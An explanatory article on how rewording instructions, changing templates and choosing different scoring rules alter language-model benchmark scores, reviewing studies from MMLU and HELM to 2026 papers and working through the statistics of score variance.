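# How instruction wording changes the benchmark scores of language models, and what score variance across instructions measures

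## Benchmark scores and the instructions behind them

A benchmark for language models is a fixed set of problems with known answers. An evaluator gives the problems to a model and reports the percentage of its replies that match the known answers. Developers quote these scores when they release a model, and leaderboards rank models by them. Each problem normally comes with a line or two of instructions, which someone chose from many wordings that would have worked equally well. A different wording can change the score even when the model, problems and known answers stay the same.

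### From one item to a benchmark average

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, a benchmark of 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Each subject is a *task*, meaning one kind of problem, and each task contains many *items*. An item is a question or other input together with its reference answer. For example, one item in the anatomy task is a question about the term for the body's ability to maintain its normal state. The options are anabolism, catabolism, tolerance and homeostasis, and the reference answer is homeostasis.

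*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM, 2022), a comparison of 30 models, shows the full text, or *prompt*, that a model receives for this item. The prompt begins with the *instruction*, the text that tells the model what to do with every item of the task: "The following are multiple choice questions (with answers) about anatomy." In HELM's runs, up to five worked examples with answers follow. The prompt ends with the question, its four options lettered A to D, and the word "Answer:".

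The model continues the text. HELM limits it to one token (a word or a fragment of one) and sets the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero, so that the model produces the token it rates most probable. A *scorer*, which can be a simple rule, a program or a second language model, then decides whether the answer is correct. Here it is a rule that checks for an exact match, so the letter D gets one point and anything else gets none. Hendrycks and colleagues used a more lenient procedure on the same kind of prompt. They compared only the probabilities of the four letters and took the highest as the model's choice, so a model had an answer even if its most probable next token was "The". Scorers can also be much stricter. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs many benchmarks itself, gives no points on one four-option test unless the reply contains "Answer:" followed by a letter,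 and the model Yi-34B-Chat averaged 15% there, ten points below random guessing.

The model's *task-level score* for anatomy is the share of anatomy items on which it earns the point. The evaluator scores the other 56 tasks the same way and averages across all 57, which contain 14,079 test items in total. The average can weight every item equally or every task equally, and the two results can differ when tasks vary in size. Hendrycks and colleagues tested the largest GPT-3 model in 2020, and it averaged 43.9%, with task-level scores ranging from 26% in college chemistry to 69% in US foreign policy.

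### One task under two instructions

The anatomy task could have opened with a different line. *State of What Art?* (Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) collected thousands of alternative instructions for existing tasks, including one task that asks for a word that does not contain a given letter. One instruction reads "Write a word that omits the letter", followed by the letter, and another replaces "omits" with "lacks". A person would treat the two as the same request. With "omits", the model Flan-T5-XL scored 54% and the model UltraLM-13B scored 62%. With "lacks", Flan-T5-XL rose to 81% and UltraLM-13B fell to 19%. An evaluator who used only "omits" would have reported that UltraLM-13B was slightly better, while one who used only "lacks" would have reported that it was far worse.

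This example needs some discounting because Mizrahi and colleagues picked it for its tiny edit and large effect, and both models are small and old by 2026 standards. The task also seems to have only 26 items, probably one for each letter of the alphabet, since all the accuracies they list for it are multiples of 1/26. Each item would then be worth almost four points, though a 43-point swing would still be a difference of eleven items.

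An *instruction set* is a group of instructions meant to describe the same task in different words. Whether two instructions describe the same task is a human judgement that people can dispute.

### Three kinds of rewording

Studies of "prompt sensitivity" change different parts of the prompt, and many report one figure for changes to several parts. It helps to separate three kinds of change, shown here on the anatomy item.

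| What changes | Example | What it touches |
|---|---|---|
| The instruction | "Choose the correct answer to each anatomy question below" as the opening line | Every item of the task, in the same way |
| The question (*question rewording*) | "What do we call the body's capacity to keep its internal conditions stable?" | One item at a time, each in its own way |
| Format or spelling | "(A)" for "A.", an extra space, a typo in "homeostasis" | Either, with the wording otherwise intact |

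*On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) covers only the middle row. A model writes five paraphrases of each benchmark question, and the answer options stay in their original order. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of changes: typos, split and merged words, stray characters around the prompt, added context such as a persona, and paraphrased questions. It reports results for each of these groups separately.

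*What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) shows that a single figure for score variation can hide which change to the prompt caused it. The study ran each benchmark under five variants of the prompt, which differed in phrasing, the position of the instruction, the presence of worked examples, output format and framing. Its "prompt-perturbation spread" is the gap between the best and worst accuracy over four of the five. On AG News, which involves sorting news stories by topic, the spread for Llama-3.2-3B was 54 points. Most of that came from the position of the instruction, not its wording. The model averaged 75% when the instruction was next to the story and scored 28% when it was farther away.

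The separation also has a statistical reason. Rewording the questions turns some wrong answers right and some right answers wrong, and in a task with many items, much of this can cancel out in the average. A new instruction applies to every item, so if it leads a model to reply in a form that the scorer rejects, the score for the whole task drops.

Changes of instruction and changes of format sometimes overlap. One widely used instruction for multiple-choice tests includes a sentence telling the model to end its reply with a line in an exact format, so removing that sentence changes both the instruction and the format. Some of the instructions that Mizrahi and colleagues call paraphrases differ only in punctuation. Replacing the final full stop with a colon raised the score of the model Nous-Hermes on the missing-letter task from 4% to 65%.

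### Notation, mean and variance

Write s(m, t, i) for the score of model m on task t under instruction i. For a scorer that marks answers right or wrong,

s(m, t, i) = (items of t that m answers correctly under i) ÷ (all items of t).

If the scorer gives partial credit, s is the average credit per item. Mizrahi and colleagues write ε(M, T, i) for the same quantity. In the example above, s is 0.54 for Flan-T5-XL with "omits" and 0.81 with "lacks".

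Suppose one model attempts one task under five instructions and scores 0.50, 0.60, 0.65, 0.70 and 0.80. The *mean* is the sum divided by five, which is 0.65. To find the *variance*, take each score's distance from the mean (−0.15, −0.05, 0, 0.05 and 0.15), square it, and average the squares:

(0.0225 + 0.0025 + 0 + 0.0025 + 0.0225) ÷ 5 = 0.01.

The *standard deviation* is the square root of the variance, here 0.10. It is easier to interpret because it is in the same units as the scores, so a typical instruction scores about ten percentage points from the mean. The *range*, highest minus lowest, is 0.30. Published variances are comparable only when the scores use the same scale, since the variance of 0.01 here would be 100 if the scores were written as percentages. Some researchers also divide by four instead of five, the usual correction when the five instructions are a sample from a larger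 pool. That gives a variance of 0.0125 and a standard deviation of 0.11.

In this example the model and the task are fixed while the instruction i varies, and the result is the *spread across instructions*. If 0.50, 0.60, 0.65, 0.70 and 0.80 were instead one model's scores on five different tasks, the variance would still be 0.01, but it would measure how much the model's performance differs between tasks. This is the *variance of task-level scores*. GPT-3's gap between chemistry and foreign policy is a difference of this kind, because the instruction was the same for both except for the name of the subject. The phrase "task-level score variance" fits both quantities, so readers can't tell which is meant unless the paper states what varied.

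### Why benchmarks settled on one instruction

MMLU opens every prompt with the same sentence, changing only the name of the subject. HELM and BIG-bench, a large collaborative benchmark, also have a single instruction per task, according to Mizrahi and colleagues, although HELM uses no instruction for some tasks, such as a test of common misconceptions. In a version of their paper dated 4 December 2026, Karmakar and Chatterjee still describe accuracy under a single prompt as the dominant way to benchmark language models. The *Task Configuration Reference* for the lm-evaluation-harness, a popular open-source program for running benchmarks, likewise lists one "description" field per task for the text that goes before the worked examples.

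One reason is cost, since every extra instruction means another pass through all the items. Five instructions turn MMLU's 14,079 test prompts into 70,395. HELM spent $9,337 on one commercial model, OpenAI's text-davinci-002, and running everything with five instructions would have cost nearly $47,000. The HELM team left all the commercial models out of its tests of prompt variations because of the price. Cost is now a somewhat weaker argument, because *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives a statistical method that runs only some combinations of item and instruction and estimates the rest. On MMLU, the method recovered the distribution of scores over 100 prompt templates with the computation of two ordinary runs.

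The other reason is comparability. HELM's policy was to give all models the same prompts, and Hendrycks and colleagues fixed the five worked examples in each subject "for consistent evaluation". The aim is for any difference in scores to come from the models and not the prompts. But models also differ in how well they handle a particular prompt, and a gap in scores may reflect that instead of how well they do the task. In HELM's own trials, one prompt format brought a model from Anthropic to 67.3% on a question-answering test but took the open model BLOOM from around 60% down to 8.5%.

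Even when two organisations each test with a single instruction, they may not use the same one. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* compares how four software libraries present GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice questions. The questions and options are identical, but the instructions all differ. One instruction is to give the correct answer, with "Let's think step by step" added; another comes after the options and is to give only the letter. When an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out in October 2024 with a stated GPQA-Diamond score of 65%, Epoch AI ran the test sixteen times and got a mean of 55%. It attributed the gap to differences in settings but could not say which, because those who publish scores often leave out the prompt and the temperature.

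### What an evaluator would want to know

The evidence so far is mixed on how much the choice of instruction matters. Changing one verb changed Flan-T5-XL's score by 27 points. But when Epoch AI varied both prompt and temperature for gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI that reasons at length before it answers, average scores on GPQA-Diamond stayed between 74% and 80%, and repeated runs of one unchanged setup varied about as much. Epoch AI thinks the prompt usually makes little difference to modern reasoning models on simple benchmarks of this kind. That may well be right, but the benchmark's 198 questions are too few to reliably detect a real effect of three or four points, and models ranked next to each other on a leaderboard often differ by that much.

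It is also unsettled whether score variance across instructions measures reliability, and researchers treat this variance in two incompatible ways. *CIF-Bench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses five instructions per task to reduce score variance, which treats the variation as measurement error to average away. Karmakar and Chatterjee want the spread reported with the accuracy, as a fact about the model that a buyer should know.

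Low variance is an ambiguous sign. A model that fails every item under every instruction has zero variance. So does a model that gets seven of ten items right under each of two instructions, even if they are not the same seven. It may get only four items right both times, while the other six *flip*, meaning they are right under one wording and wrong under the other. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), which works with paraphrased questions, warns that average accuracy can hide this instability and proposes separate figures for what a model gets right reliably, on average and at best. If only four of the ten items are right both times, the model gets 40% of items right under both instructions, 70% on average and 100% under at least one.

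## Why a change of wording changes a model's answers

A language model computes its answer from the exact text of the prompt. A tokenizer splits the text into tokens, and the model converts each token into a list of numbers. The model's layers update these numbers in turn, with each position drawing on the positions before it. The list at a given position and layer is called a *hidden state*. From the final hidden state at the last position, the model computes a raw score, or *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula called softmax converts the logits into probabilities. Two instructions with the same meaning contain different tokens, so they lead to different hidden states and usually to slightly different probabilities. Training can make the probabilities similar, but the calculation does not force them to be equal.

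### Near-ties between answers

A small change in probability changes a model's answer only if its two most likely options have similar probabilities. Suppose a model gives the correct option, C, a probability of 0.41 and option D 0.39. A new wording that shifts 0.02 from C to D makes the model's answer wrong. If C had started at 0.90, the same shift would not have affected the score.

Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions*, tested this on French questions. They removed accents or apostrophes, or added typing errors, and gave the original and altered questions to six Qwen3 and Gemma-3 models. They sorted each model's originally correct answers into four groups by the gap in probability between the model's top two options. In all six models, answers flipped to wrong most often in the group with the smallest gaps. Even the heavier edits lowered overall accuracy by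 only 0.6 to 1.8 points.

These changes were to the spelling of individual questions, so they are indirect evidence about instructions. *ProSA* (2024) provides more direct evidence. It measured confidence as the probability of the model's chosen option, averaged over a set of prompts, and found that more confident models were less sensitive to the choice of prompt.

### The same edit can help one model and hurt another

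Near-ties explain scattered flips well, but not why a whole task's score would rise or fall by dozens of points. When Mizrahi and colleagues changed "excludes" to "lacks" in the missing-letter task, Flan-T5-large's score fell by 28 points on average and Flan-T5-XL's rose by 46. The two models belong to the same family and differ mainly in size, with 780 million and 3 billion parameters. The 11-billion-parameter version's score changed by one point, and the scores of six of the 16 models tested changed by two points or less.

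The effect seems to depend on what a particular model has learned about a particular phrase, since most models should have gained from "lacks" if it were simply the clearer word. These models are old, though, and the size of the swings is weak evidence about current ones.

### Wordings seen in training

A model may have learned the wording of an instruction during training. Developers often use *instruction tuning*, which is further training on tasks written as instructions with correct responses. Sun, Shaib and Wallace (2023), in *Evaluating the Zero-shot Robustness of Instruction-tuned Language Models*, asked whether such models do better with the wordings they were trained on. They took instructions from the public training collections behind three model families, then had 36 graduate students write new ones for tasks in MMLU and BIG-bench.

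All five models in the main comparison scored lower with the new instructions. The drop ranged from 2.2 points for Flan-T5-11B to 5.6 for Alpaca-7B. The paper's text gives an average drop of over five points, but the average calculated from the overall scores in its results table is just under four. Scores also varied more across the new instructions. For Flan-T5-11B, the standard deviation across instructions rose from 2.1 to 5.2 points.

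On seven BIG-bench datasets, Flan-T5-11B scored higher on average with a familiar instruction for the wrong task than with a new instruction for the right one. The wrong instruction called for the same form of output, such as a choice between categories, so the model may have used it mainly as a cue for the format of its answer.

Sun and colleagues also compared the model's internal representations of new and familiar instructions. The model tended to lose more accuracy on new instructions whose representations were further from those of any familiar one, but the relationship was weak (p = 0.08). Familiarity therefore explains part of the effect of wording in these 2023 models, but probably not all of it. This explanation is hard to test on models whose training data is secret.

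### How hidden states move apart

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, tried to explain the effect mathematically. Let h₀ and h₁ be the hidden states that two equivalent prompts produce at some layer, and let π(y | h) be the probability that the model then gives to the correct answer y. If the two states are close, a first-order Taylor expansion gives

log π(y | h₁) − log π(y | h₀) ≈ ∇log π(y | h₀) · (h₁ − h₀).

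The gradient, ∇log π, describes how quickly the log probability changes as each number in the hidden state changes. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the size of the right-hand side is at most

‖∇log π(y | h₀)‖ × ‖h₁ − h₀‖,

which is the length of the gradient times the distance between the states. If this product is close to zero, the two prompts must give the correct answer almost the same probability.

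Liu and Chu measured both factors at every layer in 11 models of up to 4 billion parameters. They used 12 *templates* (the fixed text around each question, including any instruction). In Llama3.2-3B, on a set of science questions, the distance between equivalent prompts grew from almost 0 in the early layers to about 70, and the product of the two factors grew too. An image classifier they trained for comparison mostly did the opposite, moving pictures of the same class closer together before spreading them out again near the end. When they forced the two hidden states to be identical at a chosen layer, sensitivity to the prompt fell.

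That last experiment is good evidence that the difference passes through the hidden states. The growing product is weaker evidence, because a high upper limit allows a large difference in probability but doesn't cause one. Two hidden states can be far apart in ways that barely affect the answer. The comparison with the image classifier is also loose. The classifier's distances are between vectors scaled to length one, so they cannot exceed 2, while a distance of 70 clearly comes from unscaled vectors and may partly reflect larger numbers in later layers.

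In a second analysis, Liu and Chu recorded the next-token logit for combinations of template and question, fitted a regression with both as factors, and calculated how much of the variance each explained. The template explained more than the question in every model except the two smallest versions of GPT-2.

A template can change a model's logits without changing its answer, because the model picks the letter with the highest logit. Suppose one template gives the correct letter a logit of 12 and its nearest rival 10, and another template gives them 6 and 4. The correct letter's logit has halved, but it is still 2 higher than its rival's, so the model picks the same letter. The analysis shows that templates strongly affect logits, but it doesn't measure how often they change the answer, so it doesn't establish that the instructions matter more than the questions.

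### Interactions between words

*Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) looks at which combinations of words push a model towards the correct answer, and whether these change with the template. Its measure, Interaction-based Prompt Sensitivity (IPS), works as follows:

1. Keep the template fixed and treat the n words of the question and its options as inputs that can be switched off.
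2. Mask every possible combination of these words, which gives 2ⁿ versions of the item. For each version, record v = log(p ÷ (1 − p)), where p is the probability of the correct answer.
3. Calculate the *interaction* of each group of words, which is the effect of having them all present beyond the effects of its smaller subgroups. For two words a and b, this is v(a and b) − v(a only) − v(b only) + v(neither).
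4. Rescale the interactions so that their sizes run from 0 to 1. Do the same under a second template, and keep those larger than 0.1 under at least one of the two.
5. For each remaining interaction, divide the change between templates by the average of its two sizes:

|I₁ − I₂| ÷ ((|I₁| + |I₂|) ÷ 2).

IPS is the average of this ratio over interactions, template pairs, and items. The ratio is 0 if an interaction stays the same, 0.67 if it doubles, and 2 if it changes sign.

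In one example, the question is which of four animals does not lay eggs. Changing "Answers" to "ANSWERS" in the template switched the model from the correct option to a wrong one. The interaction between "lay" and "eggs" barely changed, from 0.62 to 0.61, but the interaction between "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" fell from 0.52 to −0.06.

Qin and colleagues ran the test on 50 open models, using five templates that differed only in details such as capital letters and separators. IPS ranged from 1.27 for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to 1.75 for Mistral-7B-v0.3, which is high for a measure that cannot exceed 2. When switching templates changed the answer, about half of the important interactions reversed sign and fewer than 7% stayed stable.

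However, most of the important interactions were also unstable when the answer stayed the same, so this instability alone can't cause a flip. Interactions may shift with nearly every change of template, but the shifts usually cancel out, and the answer changes only when the total supports another option. It is also uncertain whether the interactions describe what the model really does. The better evidence that they do is that the largest 3–5% of them were enough to reproduce the model's score closely. That all the interactions add up to the score is weaker evidence, because the algebra guarantees this for any function.

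IPS was lower in models that were larger, instruction-tuned or dense, and when the prompt included worked examples. A dense model uses all its parameters for every token, while a mixture of experts uses only some of them. For most models, the first worked example made the biggest difference. The gains came mainly from interactions between a few words, while interactions involving more than two-thirds of the words remained unstable. A separate test with paraphrased and reordered instructions supported the same four factors.

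The result for model size seems to conflict with Sun and colleagues, who found that the performance drop on unfamiliar instructions did not shrink as Flan-T5 models grew from 80 million to 11 billion parameters. But the two studies measured different things, and a larger model's scores could vary less with wording overall while still being higher with familiar instructions.

### Unclear instructions and changed tasks

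Some variation that looks like instability in the model comes from prompts that don't specify the task. *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* (Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues, 2026) compares ten minimal prompts with ten clear ones on each of seven datasets. For sentiment classification, a minimal prompt omits the instruction and the list of permitted answers, while a clear prompt tells the model to determine the sentiment and choose "positive" or "negative".

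On the multiple-choice datasets, scores varied by 20–30% on average across the minimal prompts and by 2–3% across the clear ones. Average accuracy rose by 3%, so clearer instructions mostly made the results steadier. The clear prompts may also have been more alike, which could explain part of the difference in variation. Where there were too few clear prompts, GPT-4o wrote more from existing examples, though the researchers discarded close copies.

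Minimal prompts may do so badly because they leave the model with almost no chance of producing any of the permitted labels. The evaluation picked whichever permitted label had the highest probability, but under minimal prompts these probabilities were often between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻³¹. When the models wrote free text instead, minimal prompts often did no better than random guessing.

Pecher and colleagues trained a separate classifier on the hidden states of each layer to see whether it could recover the correct label. For multiple-choice questions, the classifier did about 10% worse with minimal prompts, so an unclear prompt affected the model's internal processing as well as its output.

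Clear instructions did not remove all the variation, and they lowered every model's accuracy on a news-sorting dataset. Combining clear instructions with worked examples and an instruction-tuned model reduced the variation most reliably.

A paraphrase can also change the task. Mizrahi and colleagues tested GPT-3.5-Turbo on instructions asking for a word without a given letter, and found that its accuracy fell from 81% to 42% when the instruction said "term" instead of "word". A term can be several words long, so this is arguably a different request. Human checkers rejected 10% of the study's model-written paraphrases on one benchmark and about 16% on another.

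Published templates have similar faults. The master's thesis *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026) removed one group of templates that turned a sentence-completion dataset into topic classification. Another template required the model to identify what the question "Where is the Eiffel Tower?" was asking for, and the expected answer was "other location". No model could be expected to guess that label, so a low score on this template would not indicate instability.

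### Training models to be less sensitive

One possible remedy for a model that depends too much on familiar wordings is to train it on more wordings. Sun and colleagues tried this with paraphrases written by GPT-4. They kept the model's parameters fixed and trained a short set of extra inputs placed before the instruction, with a penalty when two paraphrases led to different output probabilities. On BIG-bench tasks with new instructions, this raised Alpaca-7B's score from 42.9% to 46.6% and Flan-T5-3B's from 51.9% to 53.7%. Retraining all the parameters made the models worse in most comparisons.

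In a more recent thesis, Sadrieh trained four Llama and Qwen models on 48 datasets and tested them on 11 others. The thesis addresses a conflict that arises in ordinary training on several templates at once, where each template produces its own gradient, a proposed adjustment to every parameter. In Llama3.2-1B, the gradients from at least two templates had opposite signs for 57% of the parameters, and averaging the gradients reduced their size by about a fifth.

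The thesis's main method, Prompt-TIES, calculates a separate gradient for each template and discards the smallest 20% of values in each. For every parameter, it then finds the sign with the larger total magnitude across the gradients and averages only the values with that sign. Sadrieh measured the result by calculating the variance in scores across templates for each item that the model could answer under at least one template.

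Prompt-TIES and a close variant roughly halved this variance in the two small models (0.6 and 1 billion parameters) but had no such advantage in the two 8-billion-parameter models. The thesis attributes this difference to LoRA, a training method that uses fewer resources because it adds a small number of new parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. That is plausible, but only the large models used LoRA, so the experiment can't separate its effect from that of size.

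Greater consistency did not always mean better answers. In a check of six especially unstable items, Llama3.2-1B trained with Prompt-TIES gave the same answer under every template on four of them, but its answer to one of those four was wrong.

Large differences between templates also remained. Across all the training methods, the gap between the best and worst template was 34% of the average score for Llama3.1-8B and 57% for Llama3.2-1B. These scores measure how much the model's written answer overlaps with the reference answer. The gaps were smaller in all four models when the test compared only the probabilities of a fixed list of answers.

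## How scoring rules add to the differences

The score gaps between Sadrieh's templates were smaller under one scorer than another, so the spread across instructions depends partly on the scorer. A different instruction can change the form of a model's reply as well as its content, and scorers differ in which forms they accept.

### Four ways to mark an answer

*Exact matching* compares the whole reply with the reference answer and gives a point only if they are the same, usually ignoring capitals and punctuation. Softer rules give partial credit for shared words. Under one such rule, "Fifty years" earns half credit against the reference "50 years".

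*Answer extraction* searches the reply for the part that contains the answer and compares only that part with the reference. The search usually uses a regular expression, a pattern of characters such as "Answer:" followed by a letter. Some evaluators use a second language model instead.

*Log-likelihood scoring* does not use a written reply. The scorer looks up the probability that the model gives to each permitted option and treats the highest as the model's choice. The original MMLU procedure, which compared the probabilities of four letters, is of this kind. Other benchmarks compare the full text of the options. If option a consists of tokens a₁ to aₙ and q is the prompt, its log-likelihood is

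log P(a | q) = log P(a₁ | q) + log P(a₂ | q, a₁) + … + log P(aₙ | q, a₁, …, aₙ₋₁).

Every term is zero or negative, so longer options tend to have lower totals, and some evaluators divide by length to compensate.

An *LLM judge* is a second language model that receives the question, the reference answer and the reply, and decides whether the reply means the same as the reference.

Suppose a model picks the correct option, D (homeostasis), on the anatomy item under three instructions that each ask for a different form of reply. The second and third forms below come from templates that *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) used for multiple-choice questions.

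| Scorer | "D" | "Answer: D" | "I have chosen option D" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match with "D" | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Extraction of the letter after "Answer:" | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| LLM judge (if it makes no error) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If the model picks the right option on 80 of 100 items and always follows the instruction, the extraction rule gives it 80% under the second instruction and 0% under the third, even though it answers the anatomy questions equally well under both.

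The accuracy of answer-extraction rules depends on the prompt. *Right Answer, Wrong Score* (Molfese, Moroni and colleagues, 2025) compared automatic scorers with human annotators on multiple-choice questions. Extraction by regular expression scored 97.9 out of 100 for agreement with the humans when the prompt fixed a reply format, 90.7 when it did not, and 84.3 when it asked the model to write out its reasoning first. For log-probability scoring, agreement ranged from 74.7 to 94.1. Fixing the format everywhere has a drawback, because the study also found that models reason better when they can write freely.

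An extraction rule can also take the wrong answer from a reply that contains the right one. The prompts in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) asked for a line reading "The answer is" and a letter, but the scorer took the last option mentioned anywhere in the response. If a model gave its answer and then explained why the other options were wrong, the scorer could take one of those options as its answer. On one test, this created a false gain of 29.8 points for a fine-tuned model over more verbose models. An instruction to explain the answer could lower a score in the same way.

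### Probabilities of answers the model was not about to give

Log-likelihood scoring avoids extraction errors, but it returns a choice even when the model would have written something else. In *Scoring the Wrong Question*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined a prompt where this happened on almost every item. The prompt quoted a multiple-choice question that ended with its own instruction to answer A, B, C or D. It then asked how many of 100 readers, given only a short note about the passage, would answer correctly, and offered the options 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90.

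The scorer compared the five numbers as possible first tokens of the reply. In one example, Qwen3-4B gave the letter A a probability of almost exactly 1, while the five numbers together got about 5 × 10⁻¹². Those probabilities look like an ordinary forecast once they are rescaled to add up to 1. When the model wrote freely, it answered the quoted question with "A" and put its forecast, 50, on the next line.

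Across 240 passages, three Qwen3 models' forecasts were no better than chance at ranking readers' successes above their failures (an average AUC of 0.49, where 0.5 is chance). Starting the reply with "Out of 100 such readers, about" raised the average AUC to 0.62. In a separate test, deleting the instruction from the quoted question stopped all three models from starting their replies with a letter, so that one line had determined what the scorer was measuring.

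The prompt is unusual because it contains two competing instructions, but an ordinary instruction could cause the same problem. A model told to reply "I have chosen option D" will probably start with "I", so a scorer that compares the probabilities of the four letters at that point is comparing unlikely continuations. Guo and colleagues propose checking the *option mass*, the total probability of the options' first tokens, and treat a median below 0.5 as a sign of trouble. The minimal prompts that Pecher and colleagues tested would often fail this check, since they left almost no probability for the permitted labels.

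A low option mass is a warning, but the score may still be useful. In another of the tests, "True" and "False" had a median mass of at most about 10⁻¹⁰ on MMLU questions, yet their relative probabilities still gave some indication of whether the model's answer was correct (AUC 0.66).

Scoring the full text of each option has a different weakness, because the result depends on how the benchmark's author worded the options. In *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026) trained one set of models on an English corpus and another on a Spanish translation of it, then tested each set in its own language. On MMLU, the English model led by 2.7 points at 1 billion parameters and 3.8 points at 3 billion.

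They then scored the models with ParaEval, a method that uses a language model to write up to five alternative wordings of every answer option. An option's score is the highest log-likelihood among its wordings. This reduced both MMLU gaps to about half a point. In an English-only comparison, one model was trained on text translated into Spanish and back. ParaEval reduced its deficit on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, from 2.3 points to 0.1.

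The argument depends on the paired models having the same knowledge. Translating the training text makes that likely, though some information may be lost. The study also varied the answer options, not the instructions, so it is only indirect evidence about how much scores vary across instructions. It does show that a log-likelihood score depends on both a model's knowledge and the probability it assigns to particular phrases. An instruction can plausibly change that probability without changing the knowledge.

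### The case that sensitivity is mostly an artefact

Hua and colleagues argue that much of the sensitivity in earlier studies came from scorers like these. They tested four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Llama-3.1, Qwen2, Gemma-2 and Ministral) and three commercial ones (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash). They used six benchmarks with 12 templates each, but left three of the open models out of NarrativeQA, a set of questions about novels and film scripts, because the texts were too long for them. All runs used greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token. Where possible, the researchers scored the results with both a conventional scorer and Gemini 2.0 Flash as judge.

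The multiple-choice templates differed in more than wording. Four of the 12 labelled the options with numbers instead of letters, and five specified the form of the reply. These are changes of format as well as instruction. Changes of this kind are the most likely to cause errors in a rigid scorer.

The clearest result is Gemma-2's on ARC-Challenge, a harder set of school science questions. Under log-likelihood scoring, its accuracy ranged from 0.25 to 0.90, with a standard deviation of 0.28. When the judge scored the answers, mean accuracy was 0.90, with a standard deviation of 0.005.

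The lower end of that range, 0.25, is the score expected from random guessing among four options. The standard deviation of 0.28 is close to 0.325, the maximum possible for scores between 0.25 and 0.90, which would require half the scores at each end. Most templates therefore scored close to one end or the other. This pattern seems much more likely to come from a scorer that works under some templates and breaks under others than from a model whose grasp of science varies with the wording.

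One of the published figures must be wrong. Hua and colleagues give Gemma-2's range under the judge as 0.17. For 12 scores with that range, the standard deviation is smallest when one score is at each end and the other ten are exactly in the middle, and it is then

0.17 ÷ √24 ≈ 0.035,

about seven times the reported value. A range of 0.017 would fit, so the decimal point has probably slipped. The main comparison survives, because a separate table in the paper also gives a standard deviation of about 0.005.

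The study also measured *ranking agreement*, the extent to which different templates put the models in the same order. It averaged Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones, over all 66 pairs of templates. The two columns below cover the same models wherever both scorers were available.

| Benchmark | Conventional scorer | Agreement, conventional scorer | Agreement, LLM judge |
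|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | Log-likelihood | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | Log-likelihood | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Log-likelihood | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| NarrativeQA | Word overlap | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| MATH | Rules for mathematical answers | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| SimpleQA | None | – | 0.81 |

The three multiple-choice rows cover only the four open models, so a single swap between neighbours in the ranking lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.8. ARC-Challenge is also the most favourable row. On GPQA-Diamond, agreement among the open models was still only 0.50 under the judge. It rose to 0.90 with all seven models, probably because the commercial models beat the open ones under nearly every template, which kept most of the ranking stable. For NarrativeQA, the paper's text gives 0.40 but its table gives 0.59.

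MATH scores were already stable under the conventional scorer, which simplifies mathematical expressions and checks whether they are equivalent. Hua and colleagues conclude that a well-designed rule can do as well as a judge. They are probably right, but the MATH result is weak evidence because the prompts may explain the stability as much as the scorer does. The templates differed mainly in labels such as "Problem" and "Solution", and only eight of the 12 had distinct wordings. They also included worked examples, which probably showed the model what form the answer should take.

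The researchers also tested two older models, in case newer models are simply less sensitive to instruction wording. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, switching to the judge cut the standard deviation from 0.14 to 0.02 and raised mean accuracy from 37% to 56%, so the old scorer had been rejecting many correct answers from that model as well.

### Stable averages and changing answers

To validate the judge, Hua and colleagues had three students grade replies to 50 questions from each benchmark. The replies came from one model per benchmark, under all 12 templates. Overall, 73% of questions got the same verdict under every template. The share was 88% on SimpleQA, 86% on ARC-Challenge, 80% on OpenbookQA, 68% on MATH, 66% on NarrativeQA and 52% on GPQA-Diamond.

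The researchers take these figures as further evidence that templates have minimal impact on correctness, but that is hard to accept for GPQA-Diamond, where Gemma-2 was right under some templates and wrong under others on 24 of the 50 questions. People had read the replies, so no rigid scorer was involved. The study does establish that average accuracy can be steady while many individual answers change.

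The two findings are compatible because scattered flips mostly cancel. ARC-Challenge has 1,172 test questions. Suppose that 14% of them flip, that each of these is right half the time, and that the flips are independent of each other. The standard deviation of the average score would then be

√(0.14 × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 1,172) ≈ 0.0055,

which is close to the 0.005 that the judge found for Gemma-2. A very low standard deviation on a large benchmark is thus what one would expect even if one question in seven were unstable.

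The percentages may overstate the instability. One odd verdict in 12 makes a question count as unstable, so if the graders made independent errors on 1% of replies, about 11% of perfectly stable questions would look unstable. The study also did not repeat identical prompts, and a commercial model such as GPT-4.1-mini may reply differently to the same prompt even with greedy decoding. Neither problem is likely to explain a figure as high as 48%, but 50 questions and one weak model are limited evidence for a general rate. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, also report steady accuracy with individual flips when prompts contain irrelevant context.

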